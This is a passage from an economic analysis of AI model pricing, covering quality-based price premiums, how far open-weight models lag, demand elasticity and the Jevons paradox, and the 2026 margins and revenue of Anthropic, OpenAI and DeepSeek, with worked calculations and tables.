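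Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of those using several relied on one for over 90% of their use. Switching costs could explain this, but so could firms preferring the best model for their work. Even so, market shares have changed a lot. By Du's figures, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

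### Differences in quality

Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed in 1982 how sellers can escape Bertrand's result by offering different qualities. In their model, two firms choose a quality and then a price. If both choose the same quality, the price war removes their profit, so one offers a worse product. Buyers who care most about quality pay extra for the better one, the rest take the cheaper one, and both firms make money. In 1983, Shaked and Sutton found that when better quality requires mostly research and adds little to the cost of each unit, only a few firms can survive, however large the market is. AI models fit that description fairly well, since most of the cost of a better model comes before the first sale.

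Amazon's tests of Ergo show how much quality can be worth. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65.4% of a set of software tasks that the company kept out of training, at an average of $1.41 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. According to The Rundown AI, Amazon says Ergo cost a tenth as much, which puts Opus 5.5 at about $14.10 per task.

Call the price of an Opus run P and the cost of repairing a failed task F. With rounded pass rates, the average cost of a task is

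Ergo: 0.1P + 0.35F

Opus 5.5: P + 0.15F

Opus is cheaper overall when 0.20F is greater than 0.9P, which means F is more than 4.5 times P. When P is $14.10 a run, F must be more than about $63, which pays for 38 minutes of work by an engineer who costs $100 an hour. The table shows this comparison for four repair costs. Its last column gives the most Anthropic could charge for an Opus run before Ergo became cheaper overall, which is $1.41 + 0.20F.

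| Cost of a failure | Total with Ergo | Total with Opus 5.5 | Highest price for an Opus run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.91 | $15.60 | $3.41 |
| $50 | $18.91 | $21.60 | $11.41 |
| $200 | $71.41 | $44.10 | $41.41 |
| $1,000 | $351.41 | $164.10 | $201.41 |

Anthropic has to set one price for customers with very different values of F, so it loses those in the upper rows and charges those in the lower rows less than they would be willing to pay.

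Buyers can also combine the two models. If a company runs every task on Ergo and sends only the 35% that fail to Opus, the average cost is $1.41 + 0.35 × $14.10, or about $6.35 per task, and the company solves at least as many tasks as with Opus alone. This requires a reliable way to spot failures. If a person has to review every result from either model, the combination is cheaper than Opus alone only while a review costs less than about $22. Where software can check the work, the company needs Opus for only about a third of the tasks.

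The gaps on Amazon's other tests are quite different. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Ergo scored 74.2% and Opus 71.3%, which would leave Opus no premium. On Terminal-Bench Science, also a public test, Opus scored 61.2% and Ergo 21.3%, so the premium would be about 0.40F, twice that on Amazon's software tasks. Amazon ran most of these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, though Ergo trails by 20 points on the test Amazon features most prominently.

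The price ratio also varies. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the programmer Adam Bien reports running one job, turning a podcast transcript into an episode page, on both models. It cost $0.21 to $0.35 with Ergo and $1.04 with Opus, so Opus cost three to five times as much rather than ten. Both models finished, but Opus returned 32 checked links to Ergo's 20 and asked before including a personal detail about the guest. Bien thought the better work justified the higher bill.

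Buyers have paid large premiums for closed models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, at about six times the price of open models. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the whole market. By August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models were Chinese, according to Liu, but American models attracted more spending. Chinese models led in spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task.

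### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers of closed models can charge for quality only while open-weight models are behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a public closed model had reached the same score and counted the days since. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days at its release on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

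Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* estimated about three months in October 2025, so the lag had not been shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, judged by the length of the tasks models can complete. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag, and British government testers reported four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

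*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises the score more than it improves the model. A customer's own work is more like a private test, so the lag that keeps prices above cost is probably longer than the lag measured on public tests.

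*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports a faster catch-up. It divides the history of language models into three periods and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. They took 8.5 months in the period that began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and about five to six months in the current one, which the paper dates from late 2025. This measure is less useful for judging prices than Epoch AI's, because closed developers had released better models by the time open ones matched the first. In the current period, OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a new model every 51 days on average. Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on the combined tests, but the staff of SemiAnalysis, where Cloutier and colleagues work, still preferred Fable for daily use, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

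A straight-line forecast of the lag has already failed once. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a trend on a single test to predict that the lag would reach zero on that date, while warning that one test was not the whole picture. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

### What would happen to prices if the lag closed

If an open-weight model failed as rarely as Opus 5.5 on Amazon's software tasks, the 0.20F in the calculation would become zero. Anthropic could then charge no more than the $1.41 that Ergo costs, a fall of 90%. Hosts of the open model would compete until its price settled near the long-run marginal cost of serving it, or above that cost while chips were scarce. The cheap rival's price can also rise, as DeepSeek's did in August.

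Closed developers face this pressure from one another sooner than from open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 64 days to match Fable 5.1's score, but Anthropic's own Opus 5.5, which Woolf considers better than Fable 5.1, arrived after three weeks at less than half the price. The top price lasts only while developers keep releasing better models. If progress slowed, as Kirk expects, open models would match the best closed ones and the top price would fall too.

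Prices can also fall while the lag stays the same, if cheaper models become good enough for most work. An entrepreneur in Los Angeles told Liu that GLM-5.2 already matched Claude on about 70% of his daily tasks. A customer who moves 70% of the work to a model at a tenth of the price pays 63% less, and the developer of the more expensive model loses 70% of its income from that customer. The size of this effect depends on the kind of work. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly chose much weaker ones.

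A seller can price tokens at marginal cost and still make a profit. In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin find that the most profitable way to sell access to a model is through contracts in which the customer commits to a budget and then draws tokens priced at marginal cost. The profit comes from the commitment. Developers mostly charge a plain price per token for API access instead, which the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* takes as a sign that they put growth ahead of short-term profit. Commitments would protect a developer's profit only while its model was better than the alternatives, because a rival with an equal model could offer the same tokens without requiring a commitment.

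## Whether growing use makes up for lower prices

Between early 2025 and October 2026, customers increased their use of AI faster than prices fell, so total spending rose. Better models and the spread of AI agents explain most of that growth. Studies of the effect of price alone find that a price cut increases use by about enough to keep revenue unchanged, though for the whole market the increase is probably too small to do so. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn of 2026, but the company was also losing market share to competitors at the time.

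### How revenue depends on elasticity

The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage rise in use that follows a 1% fall in price. If e is the same at every price, then

tokens used = A × price^(−e)

revenue = price × tokens used = A × price^(1 − e)

where A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the quality of the models and the number of customers. The table shows what happens when the price falls to a tenth of its old level.

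| Elasticity | Tokens used | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times as many | a fifth |
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | half |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times as many | double |
| 2.0 | 100 times as many | 10 times as much |

Elasticity depends on how many tasks are worth slightly less than they cost today. Suppose a company has 100 tasks a day that are each worth at least $10 to it, and another 400 worth between $1 and $10. When a task costs $10, the company does 100 of them and pays $1,000. When a task costs $1, it does all 500 and pays $500. The developer would earn more at the lower price only if the company had more than 900 tasks worth between $1 and $10.

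The formula applies only to customers who pay by the token. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same no matter how much they use, so cheaper tokens raise subscription revenue only if they attract new subscribers or lead existing ones to buy a more expensive plan.

### The Jevons paradox

The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Efficient engines made power cheaper, so people found more uses for it. His example was Scottish ironworks, which cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds while their total use of coal rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863.

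The paradox occurs only if elasticity is above one. If developers halve the computing needed for a token and the price also halves, an elasticity of 1.3 means customers use about 2.5 times as many tokens, so total computing rises by 23%. With an elasticity of 0.7, they use about 1.6 times as many, and total computing falls by 19%. Demirer and colleagues show that in a market where price equals cost, a fall in cost likewise raises spending only if elasticity is above one. The paradox concerns how much of a resource people use, so it does not guarantee the seller a profit.

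Many writers assume that the Jevons paradox holds for AI. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), for example, states that it "applies directly to the token economy" and points to DeepSeek's cheap models of January 2025, but growth in use after a price cut does not show that the price cut caused it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) more cautiously describes falling prices and rising use as consistent with a Jevons-like effect, in which cheaper tokens make it worthwhile to run jobs that were once too expensive.

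### Estimates of the response to price

Demirer and colleagues compared the daily sales of hosts that sell the same open-weight models on OpenRouter, using 32,539 observations, to estimate the percentage by which use rises when the price falls 1 percent. Comparing all models and hosts on the same day gives 0.55, which is too low because better models cost more and also attract more use. Comparing only hosts of the same model gives 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between hosts, is 1.11. Its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so use could rise by a larger or smaller percentage than the price falls.

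Part of this response comes from software. Customers can let OpenRouter choose the host, and its program favours cheap ones.

The elasticity for a single host is also higher than for the whole market, because a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts. Suppose a 10% price cut brings one host 11% more tokens, and three-quarters of the increase comes from its rivals. If every host cut its price by 10%, they would not take customers from each other, and each would sell only about 2.75% more tokens, so the market's elasticity would be less than 0.3. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. They leave the long run open, since companies may take a year or more to decide how much to use AI.

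Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated the response to the price of a model rather than a host, using weekly OpenRouter sales of 261 model versions. Their methods give different answers:

| Method | Estimated response to price |
|---|---|
| Compare versions of similar ability at different prices | 0.69 |
| Follow a version's use after its list price changes | 0.87 |
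| Infer it from developers' profit margins | 1.39 to 1.87 |

The last method assumes that developers set the most profitable price. A seller whose customers respond weakly to price can earn more by charging more, so an elasticity of 0.69 would mean that developers are charging too little. The gross margins that Zhang and colleagues observed, typically 73%, would maximize profit only if elasticity were well above one. But if developers keep prices low to win customers, customers respond less to price than this method suggests.

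These estimates also include customers who switch between models, so the market as a whole responds less to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, looked at the whole market and found an elasticity of demand below one. It found some evidence of a Jevons effect for very cheap, fast models, which people used for many more tasks. Other models priced near zero attracted little use because they were not reliable enough or did not suit any particular job.

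### The effect of better models

Customers respond much more strongly to quality than to price. Zhang and colleagues measured each model's ability from its scores on many tests. A model one standard deviation better than another at the same price had about 15 times its share of use, and the best models improved by about one standard deviation each year. To gain as much share through price alone, a developer would have to cut its price to between a quarter and a fiftieth of its current level, depending on which estimate of the price response is right.

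Better quality raises a model's share much more for some tasks than for others. The same improvement increased share about 20-fold in programming but less than twofold in trivia.

A better model can take customers from other models or bring new use to the market. Demirer and colleagues compared use before and after major releases. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly replaced older Sonnets and barely affected competitors. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained many users without an immediate fall in the use of other models, which suggests that they expanded the market. This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because other changes in the same weeks may have affected use.

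Demand for one model can collapse while the market grows. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the typical frontier model lost 96% of its share of revenue within a year, mostly to newer models from competitors. Spending on OpenRouter grew about 12-fold over a typical model's first year, so revenue from models still on sale at the end of that year fell by only about 8%. But spending on OpenRouter grew faster than the largest developers' revenue. If it had grown only as fast, revenue from those models would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

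Because so much else changed at once, growth in use does not reveal elasticity. Weekly use of OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000-fold. If falling prices had caused all of this growth, elasticity would be

e = ln(growth in use) ÷ ln(fall in price)

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given quality fell 71% a year, which implies a price elasticity of about 2.9. The average price paid fell only 17% a year, which implies an elasticity of about 19. Neither figure is a believable measure of how use responds to price, so most of the growth in use must have come from better models, new customers and new kinds of use.

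### Spending in 2026

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The number of companies paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much (a net revenue retention of 900%), according to *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026). If that figure covers the same two half-years, those customers account for about 64% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

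Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. The company had cut the price of its Opus models by 67% in late 2025, according to YipitData, but the average price paid across the market fell by only 6% as its revenue grew. For that 6% fall to explain the growth, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 28. Evans (2026) attributes the growth to AI agents that write software, for which he says companies will pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per programmer.

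Spending also rose among Vercel's customers. The May figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — June 2026* (2026) and the June figures from its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). For July, Vercel gave the changes in spending and price, which together determine the change in tokens.

| Change from the month before | Tokens | Spending | Average price per token |
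|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | +20% | +43% | almost +20% |
| June 2026 | +29% | +27% | about 0% |
| July 2026 | +59% | +37% | −13.6% |

Spending in July was 2.5 times its April level, but the average price was about the same, so lower prices cannot explain the growth over those three months. The average price then fell to 43.3% of its April level in Vercel's October index, and Woolf notes that total spending kept rising, so customers must have been using more than 5.7 times as many tokens as in April.

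Even the July figures do not show customers responding to lower prices, because the average price fell only when customers added a large number of cheap tokens.

In June, open-weight models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens but received less than 4% of spending, so their tokens sold for about a tenth as much as those of closed models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that their share of tokens had reached 56% by August. Revenue therefore grows more slowly than token use.

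### Why agents use so many tokens

Reasoning models write out long working, which adds output tokens to every answer. Agents take many steps, such as opening a file, running a test and correcting an error, and send the whole conversation back to the model at each step.

If each step adds m tokens to the conversation, the model has processed

m × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

tokens after n steps. With 2,000 tokens a step, a 50-step task uses 2.55 million tokens, although the conversation itself is only 100,000 tokens long. A 100-step task uses 10.1 million. Twice as many steps therefore need about four times as many tokens.

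The bill rises more slowly because most of these tokens are cache reads. Suppose 1,500 of the tokens added at each step are input and 500 are output. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, the 50-step task costs about $0.65 and the 100-step task about $1.79, or 2.8 times as much.

By spring 2026, agents accounted for 59% of the tokens that Vercel handled, twice their share six months earlier. Better models encourage longer tasks because they are less likely to fail partway through, and cheaper tokens encourage them too. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, customers choose longer reasoning and more tool calls when the price falls. Companies need time to redesign their work around agents, so elasticity can be higher in the long run than in a study of daily prices.

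### Companies that overspent their budgets

Some customers responded to larger bills by limiting use. Evans reports that Uber set its 2026 AI budget in late 2025, before coding agents worked well, and spent all of it in the first months of 2026. Its chief operating officer said the gains were hard to identify. Salesforce, in contrast, increased its budget tenfold.

In the spring, some companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Roytburg reports that Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings in May, and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Anthropic's coding agent. Other companies set cheaper models as the default for their staff.

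The 1% of Ramp's customers that spend the most on AI account for about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses on its platform. In August 2026, these customers cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10%, to about $7,200 a month.

If the price these customers paid per token fell by between 22% and 38%, as the averages for Anthropic and OpenAI did from 1 August, they used roughly 15% to 45% more tokens while spending less. That would imply a price elasticity of demand of about 0.6 to 0.8. The calculation is rough, because part of the fall in price came from customers choosing cheaper models. It also covers a single month, in which OpenAI and Anthropic were both cutting prices.

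### OpenAI's revenue in autumn 2026

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays these figures from a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. The company had expected about a quarter more. Its revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

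Earlier reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion, which counted sales through partners in full. Mills (2026) corrected the figure in October in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The $20 billion difference reflects this correction rather than a fall in revenue.

Two explanations fit the plateau in OpenAI's revenue. One is that customers already have as much AI as they want at current prices. According to Landymore, insiders blame the flat revenue on customers who have not increased their spending. The other is that usage grew enough to offset lower prices, as OpenAI had just introduced much cheaper models. If its average price fell by 39%, as OpenRouter's did between October and November, flat revenue would mean that customers used 64% more tokens, an elasticity of one.

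The other explanation is that customers spent their additional money on other developers' models. Forlini reports that early testers disliked GPT-6.2, that Anthropic had won many business customers, and that Google's Neon was gaining share on OpenRouter. Neon can explain little of the plateau because it came out only in late November, and Amazon's Ergo can explain none of it because it came out in December.

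OpenAI said its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. If that figure is comparable with the 50% growth in total revenue, the rest of its revenue, which is mostly from consumer subscriptions, grew by less than 50%. Flat fees would limit how much revenue OpenAI gained when subscribers used its products more.

Two months of data from one company are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Annualised revenue is also an informal measure, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure.

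### Tasks with a limited amount of work

Once AI does all of a task, demand for the task can stop responding to price. Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 claims a day and an agent uses 50,000 tokens on each. At $1 per million tokens, the insurer pays $500 a day. If the price falls to ten cents, it still has 10,000 claims and pays $50. The developer can recover the difference only if the insurer uses more tokens on each claim, for example to check for fraud.

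Lorica contrasts programming with work such as contract review. Companies may build more software when it becomes cheaper to produce, but reviewing contracts faster does not create more contracts. He also warns that software developers have been unusually keen customers for AI, and that a company's first customers often differ from the wider market.

Programming makes up about half of the classified tokens on OpenRouter, so growth on OpenRouter may not predict growth elsewhere. Evans wrote in mid-2026 that AI coding was driving all of the surge in demand. Companies may want much more software, but it is unclear how much, and their demand could still have a limit.

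Demand for quality already seems to be nearly met in some uses, such as translation. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 users paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation, compared with $1.40 for search-engine optimisation. Zhang and colleagues found that frontier models did not lose share in translation as they aged, even as newer and better models arrived. A developer therefore cannot expect translation users to pay much more for its next model.

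### Signs that demand is saturating

The clearest sign that growing use does not make up for lower prices would be a fall in total spending across all sellers while prices were still falling and new models were still improving. If only one developer's revenue stalls, its customers may have moved to other developers. Total customer spending through Vercel's service was still rising in October 2026, but part of that growth may have come from new customers.

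A price cut on an unchanged model, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna, is a more direct test. Because some of the new use would shift from other models, the test requires data on what the same customers spend on every model. OpenAI has not published those figures.

Spending by existing customers provides earlier evidence than total revenue of whether growing use makes up for lower prices. Anthropic's net revenue retention of 900% cannot last, because its customers started from small amounts. Even at 300%, they would be tripling their spending in a year. If the figure approached 100%, nearly all of the company's growth would have to come from new customers.

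New models could also stop increasing total use and only replace use of older ones, as new Sonnets did. Better quality would then no longer make up for lower prices, and revenue would depend only on how much those lower prices increase use.

If demand were saturated, chip rental prices would also fall, because hosts with too few customers would have idle machines, but those prices rose during 2026. If they start to fall, the cause could be weaker demand or many new data centres opening at once, and finding out which would require a count of tokens.

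## What margins AI developers earn

DeepSeek and Anthropic appear to charge customers five or six times what it costs to serve them. But their profits are small or negative, because they also pay for training, staff and, in DeepSeek's case, a free chat app. OpenAI lost more money in the third quarter of 2026 than it took in. Anthropic's margin for the same quarter was 42%, 15% or −3%, depending on which costs the calculation includes.

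### Five measures of what a developer earns

The narrowest measure is the API margin, which covers only customers who pay for access through the API:

API margin = (API revenue − cost of serving API customers) ÷ API revenue

A developer that sells $100 of API access and spends $20 running the model for those customers has an API margin of 80%, so its price is five times its serving cost. At a margin of 50%, the price is twice the serving cost, and at zero the two are equal. API margin is the most direct evidence of whether competition has pushed price down to cost.

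Gross margin applies the same formula to the whole company, including subscribers and, in most cases, the cost of serving free users.

Revenue per compute dollar, which Anthropic calls compute efficiency, is revenue divided by all spending on computing, including training and research. A ratio of 2 means that computing costs equal half of revenue.

Operating profit is what remains of revenue after every cost of running the business, including salaries and marketing. Many companies also publish an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out costs that they consider unusual or that use no cash, such as paying staff in shares.

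Operating cash flow counts money when it arrives or leaves. A company can report an operating loss and still take in more cash than it spends if some of its costs are in shares or if it earns interest on money from investors.

### Anthropic's revenue and computing costs

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026, with accounts to the end of June. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. The table uses figures from both filings as reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, by Tully, and by *Anthropic*, a profile from Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. For some quarters, the cost of computing is calculated from the published totals, ratios and growth rates.

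| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Compute as a share of revenue | Revenue per compute dollar | Operating result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 251% | 0.40 | loss |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 177% | 0.57 | loss |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 148% | 0.68 | loss |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | about 3.0 | about 145% | 0.69 | loss |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 72% | 1.40 | −1.67 |
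| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 48% | 2.08 | +0.97 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 58% | 1.72 | −0.57 |

Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 31-fold and its computing costs rose sixfold. The second quarter of 2026 was the only profitable quarter of the seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

Contract timing helps explain the sudden profit. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note that Anthropic usually arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs in any quarter are largely fixed. They compare it to an airline that has leased its aircraft and earns a profit only if it fills the seats. When demand for Claude rose in the spring, Anthropic sold far more from capacity it had mostly already arranged. Between the first and second quarters,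 computing costs rose by only 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

In the third quarter, Anthropic needed more capacity than it had arranged, and its computing costs rose by 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

### Why Anthropic's profit disappeared in the third quarter

Anthropic attributed its operating loss of $567 million mainly to two expenses, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing capacity, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares.

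The donation charge caused the loss. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same percentage as in the second quarter. Eastmoney's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元同比增长1127% 调整后营业利润24.63亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the amended filing, puts adjusted operating profit at $2.46 billion, up from $2.24 billion. Revenue grew faster, so the adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%.

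Expensive short-term capacity could explain most of the lower margin. Anthropic would have had to spend $1.7 billion less on computing to keep earning $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing. If short-term capacity cost about 50% more than the same capacity under a long contract, $5.0 billion of spending on it would include a premium of $1.7 billion. Anthropic has not published the actual premium.

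The comparison also makes the second quarter look slightly better than it was. Capacity under longer contracts cost $4.9 billion in the third quarter, less than Anthropic spent on all its computing the quarter before, so the company probably bought some short-term capacity in the second quarter too. If so, the premium would have to be higher than 50% to explain the whole decline.

Lower prices had a smaller effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. If customers had used just as much at the old prices, revenue per compute dollar would have been 1.78 instead of 1.72. On that assumption, lower prices explain about a sixth of the fall from 2.08.

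That share could grow. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so its lower prices affected only the last nine days of the quarter. Fable 5.1's cheaper cache reads applied for only 30 days.

Revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to a series of poor models, saying customers disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 but were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that use is seasonally low in summer. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products, including its coding agent, Claude Code, is close to saturation.

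Sacra's estimates of annualised revenue fit a temporary slowdown better. They rise from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, which implies little growth in August and September and strong growth in October, after the release of Opus 5.5. These are outside estimates of an informal measure, so a difference of a few billion dollars between months may mean nothing.

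### The same quarter by different measures

The next table starts with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and subtracts one group of costs at a time to reach its net loss. The share-based items come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026), and the revaluation of the notes comes from Sacra.

| Step | Amount ($ billion) | What remains ($ billion) | Share of revenue |
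|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.96 | 16.96 | 100% |
| Subtract all computing, including training | 9.86 | 7.09 | 42% |
| Subtract other staff, sales and running costs | 4.63 | 2.46 (adjusted operating profit) | 15% |
| Subtract pay in shares and donation matching | 3.03 | −0.57 (operating loss) | −3% |
| Subtract revaluation of investors' notes and other items | 22.72 | −23.29 (net loss) | −137% |

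The last step is almost unrelated to Anthropic's business because it is mostly a revaluation of investors' notes, which costs the company no cash.

Anthropic's operating cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was $6.6 billion, including about $2.7 billion in the third quarter. Adjusted operating profit over the nine months was about $4.1 billion, and Anthropic earned another $2.4 billion in interest on its cash and investments, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. More than a third of the cash flow was therefore interest, mostly on money from shareholders, and this interest will shrink as Anthropic spends that money.

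*Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) gives Anthropic a margin of 80% before training costs, which belongs above the table's second row. If that margin subtracts only the cost of serving customers, and if it also held in the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion on serving and the other $6.5 billion of its computing bill on training and research. On those assumptions, customers paid five times what it cost to serve them, and Anthropic spent nearly half of the difference on training and research.

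This split can't be checked against the accounts, because Anthropic reports serving and training together as compute and infrastructure. Strauss and O'Reilly want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require more disclosure. Oil and gas producers have to publish how much they produce, the average price they receive and the average cost of a barrel, but Anthropic doesn't publish how many tokens it sells or its revenue and cost per token.

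### Estimating a gross margin from compute spending

Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026), a private-markets research company, used Anthropic's computing costs to estimate its second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. At the time, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic expected to spend 56 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue, which would leave 44 cents. PitchBook's estimate therefore seems to count all computing, including training, as a cost of serving customers.

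The same method, applied to the final accounts, gives 52% for the second quarter and 42% for the third. These are low estimates of the true gross margin, but they are useful for comparing quarters. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May required a gross margin of 40% to 50% and 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion. If the margin fell below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of the company's fair value would drop by 70% to 81%.

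A developer deciding whether to serve one more customer can leave out training costs, because the model already exists, but an investor judging whether the business is profitable has to include them. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A developer that stopped training new models would keep its 80% margin for a few months, but its revenue would shrink quickly.

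### DeepSeek's ten-month rule

DeepSeek's API margin is the best-documented of any developer, because the company's rule of earning back the cost of its equipment within ten months predicts it. Suppose the equipment costs K and lasts 60 months. Monthly revenue is then K ÷ 10, and the monthly cost of wearing out the equipment is K ÷ 60, so

API margin = 1 − (K ÷ 60) ÷ (K ÷ 10) = 1 − 10 ÷ 60 = 83.3%

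DeepSeek reported a margin of 82.9% for January to July 2026. The rule leaves out electricity. If electricity is 8% of serving costs, as it is for the large owner of a B300 server, including it lowers the predicted margin to about 82%. The reported margin lies between the predictions with and without electricity.

The calculation depends on how long the chips stay useful. The table shows the margin for other equipment lives and payback times.

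| Equipment lasts | Payback in 10 months | Payback in 20 months | Payback in 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 72% | 44% | 17% |
| 4 years | 79% | 58% | 38% |
| 5 years | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 6 years | 86% | 72% | 58% |

If new models make DeepSeek's chips obsolete after three years, its true API margin is closer to 72%, and the company has been recording too little depreciation each month. If competition pushed prices down to long-run cost, DeepSeek could expect no margin, and its equipment would take its whole useful life to pay for itself, ignoring borrowing costs.

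DeepSeek's gross margin over the same seven months was reportedly 44.6%, little more than half its API margin, and the company made a net loss. Its revenue for the period was 475 million yuan (about $70 million), according to 张's report on its accounts. If all of that came from the API, DeepSeek spent about 81 million yuan on serving paying customers and more than twice as much, 182 million, on other services, most likely its free chat app.

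The API also accounts for a small part of DeepSeek's computer use. Its 475 million yuan in seven months would justify about 680 million yuan of equipment under the ten-month rule. DeepSeek reportedly spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in those months, 16 times as much. Some of that was probably for training, and some of the equipment was not yet earning anything. The 82.9% margin is therefore only weak evidence of whether the company can support itself, although it is good evidence about DeepSeek's prices.

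### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's gross margin was reportedly 39% in the first quarter of 2026, so serving all its users, paying or not, cost 61 cents per dollar of revenue. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August, according to Sacra, and many of them pay nothing. OpenAI's API margin could therefore be far above 39%, just as DeepSeek's API margin is far above its gross margin.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). So its costs were about $20.9 billion. If its gross margin was still 39%, serving users cost $6.1 billion and everything else, including training, cost $14.8 billion, almost one and a half times its revenue.

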